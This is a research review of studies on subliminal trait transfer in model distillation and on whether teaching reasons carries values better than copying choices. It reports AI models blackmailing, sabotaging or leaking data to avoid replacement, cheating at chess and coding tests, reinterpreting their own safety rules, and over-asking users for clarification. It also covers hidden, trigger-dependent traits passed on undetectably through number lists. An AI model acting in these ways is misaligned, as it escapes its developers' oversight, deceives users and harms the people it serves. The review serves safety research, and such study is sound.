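*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the effect lasts through a whole training run. The network has ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial parameters as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55.3% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

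On 78% of training steps, the student's update had a component that improved digit recognition. This component was tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but its effect accumulated over training. When Kitkana and Arora removed it from the updates, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before, so a developer could not have detected the difference from the distillation loss alone.

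In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah looked for the part of a similar network that carries the trait. Freezing the student's first layer of weights stopped the transfer, but freezing the output layer did not. They argue that because both models start with the same output layer, the student can match the teacher's outputs by making its internal representations more like the teacher's. When they varied the student's initialisation gradually, its accuracy correlated at 0.98 with CKA, the measure of representation similarity used in the image experiments above. The freezing experiments make their explanation plausible for this small network, though the correlation alone wouldn't establish a cause.

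Something similar seems to happen in language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that a system prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction. Training on the teacher's numbers gave the student a similar shift. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the trait, and removing the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. This helps explain how a trait can pass to a student from a teacher that differs only in its prompt.

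### Low-rank fine-tuning

Early results with open models were inconsistent, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) proposed an explanation in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each weight matrix, written as the product of two thin matrices whose width is called the rank. For a weight matrix with 3,584 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 12.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 correction has 7,168.

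With 10,000 training examples, Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats transferred best at LoRA rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Transfer was weaker at higher and lower ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. They concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA.

Later experiments contradict this conclusion. Feng and colleagues point out that the earlier comparison used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need much higher rates. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank increased. On the 25,800 lists that produced the 87% result at rank 1, full fine-tuning gave only 3%. But with 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. These figures come from the learning rates that produced the most transfer, so a typical training run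 might show less.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with many adjustable parameters can memorise a small set of lists. A student with fewer parameters, or with too many lists to memorise, does better by learning what the lists have in common, including the teacher's preference. This fits their finding that, for students with many adjustable parameters, repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times transferred the preference less well than adding new lists. Penalties that keep a student's weights close to their starting values also increased transfer, though a developer might have expected them to protect against unwanted changes.

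Nief and colleagues also found that the trait depends on context. They trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. When they tested the student with the same prompt, 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals mentioned wolves. The figure was 13.0% with an empty system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt. A hidden trait can therefore depend on an unrelated detail of the training context, and a test that changes this detail could miss it.

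### Students with a different starting point

Transfer is much stronger when teacher and student share a starting point, but it can happen without one. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small Pythia students on numbers from teachers that preferred various animals. The models differed in their random initial weights, the order of their original training data, or both. The table shows how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median increase among those students.

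| What the teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Both (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The strongest transfer between different models often appeared only after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. In larger models, Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer when a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters wrote the training text for a Nemotron student. The student's accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

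This limits the role of subliminal learning in ordinary distillation, because a small student can't share initial weights with a larger teacher. The effect matters more when the teacher and student are versions of the same model, as in the safety repairs by Guo and colleagues.

The student's own weights also affect what a list of numbers teaches it. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on random numbers with no teacher. They could change which animal a model named as its favourite by leaving selected numbers out of the loss. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between versions trained by the same recipe with different random seeds. This preliminary result suggests that people can't find the risky numbers just by reading the data.

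### When the student writes the text

Askin and colleagues tested whether on-policy distillation, in which the student trains on its own text instead of the teacher's, protects the student from inheriting the teacher's hidden traits. They made 8-billion-parameter Llama models misaligned by training them on harmful medical or sports responses, then used them as teachers for students that started from the original model. The training prompts were either ordinary questions on many subjects or mathematics problems. The table shows how often the students later gave coherent but misaligned responses to medical and sports questions. The teachers averaged 83.3%, and the original model averaged 6.7%.

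| Training method | Ordinary questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy, with scores for the student's tokens | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy, with the teacher's full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

In a separate test with Qwen models, Askin and colleagues removed misaligned responses from the student's own text before each update. This discarded 15–20% of the samples, but the student became as misaligned as it did without the filter. When a misaligned Llama teacher supplied probabilities for correct reference solutions in mathematics that it had not written, the student's misalignment rate was still 21.8%.

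The teacher's probabilities can reveal a trait directly, so not all of these results depend on hidden signals in the text. A teacher with a preference for bears gives "bear" a slightly higher probability in many places, even if the student never writes the word. Tang and colleagues found that on-policy distillation transferred a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Transfer fell sharply when they removed 43 animal-name tokens from a version of the loss that used only the teacher's most probable tokens. Between two Pythia models of different sizes, almost none remained in the direction they tested. So a student that copies probabilities may not need the same starting point as the teacher, because it receives more direct information about the trait.

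The teacher also influenced the kind of misalignment the student acquired. Askin and colleagues trained one teacher to give harmful medical tutoring and another to write misleading sports summaries, then had each teacher score text the other had written. With the medical teacher, students gave misaligned responses to about 52% of test questions, whichever model wrote the text. With the sports teacher, the figure was 13% or 16%.

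Good conduct can transfer in the same way. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher, all three methods brought the students close to the original model's level of alignment, an even more complete transfer than that of misalignment. However, the students had been aligned before a short period of harmful training, so the teacher may only have restored what they had recently lost. Giving good conduct to a model that had never had it would probably be harder.

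### Partial damage and related traits

How much a student inherits depends on how much its teacher was altered. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened two teachers' refusals by subtracting the refusal direction from their activations. Each teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and students that started from the same model as their teacher were trained on its answers. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model complied with.

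| Strength of the change | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

König and colleagues calculate a transfer ratio by dividing the student's increase by the teacher's. For Qwen at the strongest setting, this is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61. Qwen's ratio rose steadily as the change grew stronger. Llama's stayed near zero until the teacher was complying with almost every request, so a safe student is weak evidence that its teacher is safe.

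The students trained on an unaltered teacher's answers hardly changed, so ordinary fine-tuning can't explain these increases. But the filter removed only broken replies, so a more permissive tone could have remained in the text, and the transfer may not have been entirely subliminal.

A student may also acquire a trait related to the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how much training on a teacher's outputs raised the student's log-probability of 30 possible answers, such as colours. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred.

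The teacher's trait came first in only about a quarter of cases, but it had 29 competitors, so chance alone would have put it first about 3% of the time. The gains also tended to go to answers similar to it. If values behave like colours, a student of a teacher that protects users' files might instead become reluctant to run any command.

### Skills and conditional rules

Most of these experiments transferred a simple preference or a broad tendency to behave badly. Dubiński and colleagues tested more complex traits. Except in the Nemotron test, their teachers and students started from the same model. One teacher counted letters correctly 95.2% of the time. Training a student on this teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised the student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. No system prompt they tried raised the original model's accuracy above 29.8%. Another teacher cheated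 in a chess environment where it could win only by cheating. Students trained on numbers it generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

They also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, and in English otherwise. The student learned from lists of numbers that contained no names or French. It answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names from the teacher's training and 20.2% of prompts with new women's names, but never to prompts with men's names or no name. To learn this, the student needed the teacher's probabilities for about 90,000 lists. A student trained only on the teacher's text needed 4.5 million lists and reached at most 17.0%.

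This is the most relevant result for intent, because intent depends on how behaviour changes with circumstances. The student learned both a response and the condition that triggers it, though its training data showed neither. A student could conceivably acquire a coding agent's habit of asking before it destroys someone's work, even if no folders appeared in its training data. Copying outputs can therefore transfer more than surface behaviour.

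But subliminal learning would be a poor way to transfer good conduct deliberately. The French-speaking student followed the rule less than a quarter as often as its teacher, and a coding agent that asked for permission that rarely would still destroy a lot of work. The developer also couldn't choose which traits to transfer, since the theorem applies equally to caution and cheating. None of these experiments tested whether a student acquired a full set of values, such as one that would lead it to protect the only copy of a file but delete it once the user confirmed a backup.

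## Does teaching the reasons carry values further than copying the choices?

Explaining a value is a more direct way to transfer it than training on lists of numbers. Many reward functions fit the same policy, so even a perfect set of choices doesn't determine the aim behind them, and an explanation could rule out some of the possible aims. If the coding agent declines to delete files because "you'd lose an hour of work that exists nowhere else", its aim probably isn't just to avoid the delete command. But a student trained on that sentence might learn the aim or only learn to produce the sentence.

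### What models infer from examples alone

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested what language models conclude from examples that fit two explanations equally well. Each prompt describes a user's past choices between two AI agents, and the agent the user picks always has the same value and the same superficial feature. One user might always choose an agent that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. The model then has to predict whether that user would choose a harm-avoiding agent that writes informally or a fair one that writes formally. The score is how often the prediction follows the value. CoinRun had the same structure, with the coin in place of the value and the right-hand end of the level in place of the writing style.

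Six of the values were moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as making up for past errors, and five, such as tradition, came from Schwartz's theory of basic human values. GPT-4o proposed the superficial features, and the researchers kept 20 that people rated as shallow, widely applicable and not obviously better in either direction. They combined these into 400 preference patterns, set in fields such as healthcare and finance, and wrote 12,000 test questions. Each question came after 5, 20 or 40 examples.

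People checked these materials in three ways. They classified each pair of opposites as a deep value or a shallow preference, and agreed with the researchers about 90% of the time for the features that made the final list. When they knew which value a user favoured, they predicted in 91% of trials that the user would choose the matching option. When they knew which value and feature each option was supposed to have, they told the two options apart in 98% of trials.

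The nine models followed the deep value only 30% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 40%. Forty examples worked no better than five, which makes sense because every example contained the same coincidence. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the deep value raised the average only to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, perhaps because their reasoning often mentioned the superficial features. The models did well when the prompt named the values behind the options, so their main difficulty seems to have been working out which value a user's choices reflected.

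A score of 30% isn't clearly a mistake, though. The examples fit a preference for formal writing as well as they fit a concern about harm, and some people do choose by style. None of the three human studies gave people the models' task, so we don't know how often a person would have followed the value. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

More importantly for distillation, Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't train any models. They tested whether a model could predict an imaginary user's preferences from examples in its prompt, which doesn't directly measure the model's own values. The result suggests that a student might favour a superficial explanation of a teacher's choices when a deeper one fits equally well, but testing that would require training the student on those choices.

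### Explanations as something to predict

An older experiment did train its agents, and explanations determined which of several possible features they learned to use. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, rewarded agents in a simulated room for picking the odd one out of several objects. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture, so an agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to use.

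Agents trained on the reward alone mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature to learn. Other agents also had to predict a short explanation that mentioned only one feature, such as shape. These agents chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, even though the rewards were the same and the test contained no explanations.

The explanations added no new situations or choices, so they must have changed which rule the agents learned from the existing ones. Their content also mattered, because in other versions of the task, explanations taken at random from different rooms gave no benefit. Supplying the correct explanations as input, instead of training the agents to predict them, did not help either. Perhaps the explicit instruction in the Deep Value Benchmark did so little for a similar reason, although those models already understood language and these agents had to learn it from scratch.

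Still, "the shape is unique" is much simpler than a moral reason. It refers directly to the relevant feature, which the agent could see in every room.

### Documents before demonstrations

Li, Wichers and colleagues tried something similar with language models and values in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). A model spec is a document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave and, sometimes, why. Li and colleagues generated many documents discussing a spec and trained a model on them after general pretraining but before it learned from example conversations.

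In their simplest experiment, the example conversations expressed tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One spec attributed these tastes to valuing affordable, accessible things, and another to a fondness for American culture. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations. The first model then preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

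Since both models learned from the same cheese conversations, the difference must have come from the documents. But models trained on the documents and then on general instructions, without the cheese conversations, showed the values less strongly. Learning the cheese preferences seems to have strengthened whichever value the documents had connected with them.

The more realistic experiment involved an AI agent that handles a company's email. The agent discovers that the company may replace it, and it can try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. The spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, why the ends may not justify the means for a model with limited knowledge, and how Buddhist ideas about impermanence might apply to the model's existence. The example conversations were single exchanges with a user, with no tools or emails.

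Combining the documents with the conversations reduced harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the conversations came close to this alone. The comparison method used no documents but trained on conversations that included the model's written reasoning, and its rates were 48% and 14%. Both methods supplied reasons, so these results don't compare teaching reasons with copying choices alone. The documents did better than the comparison method even when the conversations that followed them contained no written reasoning.

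The documents' advantage shrank as Li and colleagues increased the number of example conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. The documents improved results at every size, and with them Qwen3 needed about a tenth as many conversations with reasoning to reach the same rate of harmful behaviour. That comparison excludes the 41 million tokens of documents. At the largest sizes, however, conversations with reasoning brought Qwen3's rate close to zero without any documents. The test can't distinguish the two methods when both score near zero, so the documents may produce better values or may only reach the same result with fewer conversations.

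The test was also more familiar than it looks. Self-preservation was the main subject of both the spec and the test, although working through emails with tools is very different from answering one question. A student that had learned a general concern for others should also behave well in dilemmas unrelated to its own survival.

### Rules, explained rules and more rules

A longer spec might help because it explains its rules, or only because it has more content. To find out which, Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. One listed only the rules. Another explained the values behind each rule, and a third divided each rule into many narrower ones until it was as long as the explained version. All three used the same amount of training data.

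Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. The clearest advantage of the explanations was in preventing "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with many narrower rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

This is plausible. A coding agent that knows only "never delete a user's files without permission" could overwrite them and point out that it deleted nothing. A rule against overwriting would close that loophole but leave others. An agent that knows the deletion rule exists to protect the user's work would find it harder to misread. However, these figures describe the models' reasoning, and a model could stop misquoting its rules without acting any better.

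### Teaching Claude why

The strongest evidence that reasons help comes from Anthropic's work on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in three fictional tests. At first, the model did one of these things 22% of the time.

Researchers first generated scenarios much like the tests and trained on about 10,000 responses in which Claude chose not to misbehave. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and act openly within established rules, and removed the instruction before training. Claude made the right choice in these responses too, but explained more of the ethics behind it. Training on them reduced misbehaviour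 to about 3%.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Correct choices in test-like scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Correct choices with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The data in the last row looked much less like the tests. In it, a user asks for help with a problem that they could solve by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and Claude, which has no tools and faces no threat, gives thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. These results are consistent with the model having learned something more general than how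 to pass the tests.

Claude drafted each answer, reviewed it alongside the relevant section of its constitution (Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have), and rewrote it. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewrite, misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no training, so the subject of the advice doesn't explain the result. The quality of the answers matters, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, because rewriting may have improved the reasons, the advice itself, or both.

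The comparison between 15% and 3% has a similar problem. The extra instructions also included being transparent and deferring to people, and in one published example Claude plans to document the issue and raise it through proper channels. The better responses therefore showed more good conduct as well as more reasoning about it. Dataset size doesn't explain the difference, because limiting each dataset to 8,000 responses gave similar results.

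This was also self-distillation, since Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the training data and learned from it. Subliminal learning is strongest under these conditions, so some of the improvement could have come from patterns in the text unrelated to the visible reasons. Training an unrelated model on the same responses would help show how much of it did.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. With a large set of both, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefits of documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

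### Documents that made little difference

Other developers have had less success with documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes training one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose a good action over a bad one, and another copy on documents about AIs that chose the bad action. Both kinds of document included the AI's reasons. The models then learned mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

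The two models differed as expected on questions similar to the documents. But they scored about the same on most tests of chat behaviour, and on agentic tasks neither differed significantly from a model trained on no such documents. In one chat test, the model trained on bad examples behaved better than the one trained on good examples, and both behaved better than the model trained without the documents. OpenAI suggests that either set of documents may have made alignment more salient to the model, regardless of what the AIs in them chose to do.

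This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who found that documents needed to be followed by examples of good behaviour. OpenAI's documents were also stories about various AIs and didn't set out principles for the model itself. But the result shows why a comparison with no documents is not enough. If OpenAI had tested only the good documents, it might have credited their content with improvements that the bad ones also produced.

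Google DeepMind had more encouraging results when it adapted these methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Example conversations improved the model's behaviour on all four alignment tests, and documents usually helped further. But DeepMind needed many weeks to get any benefit from the documents, because early versions often damaged the model's abilities. Models trained on those versions could list the intended traits when asked for important principles, but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

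The model also picked up unwanted habits from the example conversations. To teach good judgement about when to act, the team included many conversations in which the model asked the user to clarify an unclear request. Asking made sense in each of these conversations, but the model learned to do it all the time, even for "What is 1+1?". A coding agent could similarly learn to ask permission when it doesn't need to.

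### Predicting what one value does to others

A developer who explains a value to a student model will want to know which other values change with it. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured this for 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They fine-tuned four open models on one value at a time, using either example responses or preferences between responses. They then gave each model scenarios in which two values conflicted and scored how well its actions followed each value.

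Let a be the original model's score for some other value, and a′ its score after training. The effect is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, or (a′ − a) / a if it falls

If training a model to be honest raises its score for respecting privacy from 0.6 to 0.8, the effect is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, or half of the possible gain. If the score falls to 0.45 instead, the effect is −0.15 / 0.6 = −0.25.

Liu and colleagues tried to predict these effects before training. One method used a separate text model to compare written descriptions of the values. Another represented each value as the difference between the language model's average activations for responses that supported it and for responses that opposed it, then compared these differences. The similarity of the descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects, while the best methods based on activations reached 0.45.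 Because the similarity between two values is the same in both directions but the effects aren't, no method based on similarity could exceed about 0.89.

So two values with similar descriptions may have different effects in training. This is a risk for anyone writing explanations, because a student may connect the stated value with others in ways its description doesn't suggest. But Liu and colleagues used the descriptions only to make predictions, so this isn't evidence that training on descriptions fails.

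They also trained 64 versions of a Qwen model, each on a different set of six values. They then inserted a response that violated one of those values into the conversation and tested how well each version kept to its values afterwards. Models did better when the values in their set had similar activations (a correlation of 0.43), but the similarity of the values' descriptions didn't significantly predict how well they did. A set of reasons that looks coherent to its author may therefore not be coherent for the student.

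### Narrower aims or wider coverage?

Richer text may help by narrowing the set of aims that fit the teacher's choices, as the explanations did in the odd-one-out task. Or it may help by covering more behaviour, so that fewer situations are new to the student. Either would improve scores on today's tests, but a student that benefits only from coverage will be no safer in situations unlike its training data.

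The range of situations covered in training matters. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary chat scenarios containing harmful requests and added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions. The tools were never useful, the users' requests stayed the same, and the additions gave Claude no new reasons to behave well, but it improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests.

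The cheese experiment is the best evidence for narrowing in a language model, because the two models learned the same choices and differed only in the reasons they were taught. But a document about affordability may mention things other than cheese, and a student could learn opinions about transport directly from it. A stricter version would discuss the value only in connection with cheese and test whether the models still differed on other topics.

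Another useful control is to remove the reasons from otherwise identical responses. *Conditional misalignment*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuning that leaves hidden bad behaviour, reports this control for a model trained on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that presented this as a game. When later tested with the same prompt, the model gave misaligned responses 18.4% of the time. Training on responses that included written reasoning lowered this to 3.1%, but training on the same responses with the reasoning removed lowered it to 6.3%, so most of the improvement must have come from something else about the responses.

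Researchers can also keep the right choices but pair them with worse reasons. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* did this with coding problems that included one incorrect test. The researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, kept only the honest solutions, and trained the model on them without that prompt. About a third of the reasoning behind these solutions stated an intention to pass the tests. After training, the model cheated more often.

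The same data also raised cheating in GPT-4o. It lowered cheating in two GPT-4.1 models that had already cheated often, but every model cheated more after this training than after training on honest solutions with the cheating prompt left in. Since the effect appeared in several models, it probably wasn't entirely subliminal. The researchers didn't train a model on the solutions without the reasoning, though they agreed with readers that this would be a valuable test. If cheating still rose, the reasoning couldn't be the whole cause.

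Swapping reasons between examples keeps the amount and style of the text the same. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) swapped explanations between examples in a model's prompt. This usually lowered accuracy, though only slightly on some datasets. Explanations from unrelated datasets lowered it more consistently, but didn't make the models useless. A student could also get some benefit from reasons that don't fit the choices, so a developer would need to subtract that benefit before concluding that the right reasons worked.

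The equivalent for documents is a collection with no moral content. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) includes one, generated by almost the same process as its documents about Claude's constitution but based on an invented handbook on careful work. The handbook covers topics such as handling mistakes but leaves out ethics, honesty and AI. If both collections improved behaviour equally, the constitution's values couldn't be the reason.

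### Reciting reasons without acting on them

A student model might also learn the reasons and the choices separately. It would then explain, if a user asked, why destroying someone's work is wrong, but still overwrite someone's files while doing a task.

Existing models already make choices that only weakly match the values they report. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a standard questionnaire about values and asked them to choose between actions in 3,000 situations based on Reddit posts. The correlation between the values the models reported and the values their choices reflected was only about 0.3, so asking a model about its values is a poor way to predict how it will act. The correlation for people was about 0.4, so a weak match doesn't mean that a model has no values.

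*The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) observed the gap within a single task. Agents told to favour a value such as sustainability named the value, found options that fitted it and discussed the trade-offs, but then often chose something convenient, such as an item with a prominent discount.

Kutasov and colleagues checked whether models trained on the constitution were merely reciting it. Models that remembered more of it also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often, which they take as a sign that the models had partly internalised it. This is reasonable evidence, but training on more documents could improve all three without any one causing another. They also found that models answered "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" differently, which suggests that some of what they had learned was knowledge about a character called Claude.

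More demanding tests challenge the model or make it use what it has learned. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested whether models defended a persona's false beliefs when challenged and whether they relied on those beliefs in later reasoning. Models that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned defended the beliefs in 56% of cases and relied on them in 82%. Similar tests could show whether a student model defends a value under pressure and applies it to a problem that doesn't mention it.

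Training a model to act on its stated reasons can also make those reasons seem to guide its behaviour more than they do. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to follow rules it had stated. Afterwards, an observer who hadn't seen the rules could predict its behaviour 78.5% of the time, up from 73.0%. The model had partly moved towards generally good behaviour that anyone would expect, whatever its rules were. A test of whether a stated reason guides a student should therefore check whether knowing the reason improves predictions of what the student does.

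Rewarding good explanations directly may not be enough either. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) trained models to judge responses, rewarding them for matching people's reasons as well as their verdicts. Agreement with people's reasons rose by 12.1% on material like the training data, but only by 1.4% on other material.

This suggests a direct experiment with the coding agent. One student would first train on documents explaining that the agent protects work that can't be replaced, and another on documents explaining that the delete command always needs approval. Both would then train on the same examples of declining to delete a user's edited files. Finally, the developer would test both students on cases involving overwriting and backups, which neither set of documents would mention.

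| What the student learned | Overwriting the edited files | Deleting files that have a backup |
|---|---|---|
| To protect irreplaceable work | Asks first | Goes ahead |
| To get approval for deletion | Goes ahead | Asks first |

If the students behaved as in the table, teaching the reasons would have narrowed their aims. If they differed only after the developer added documents about overwriting and backups, the benefit would come from covering those topics in training. If they gave different explanations but took the same actions, they would only be repeating their training text.
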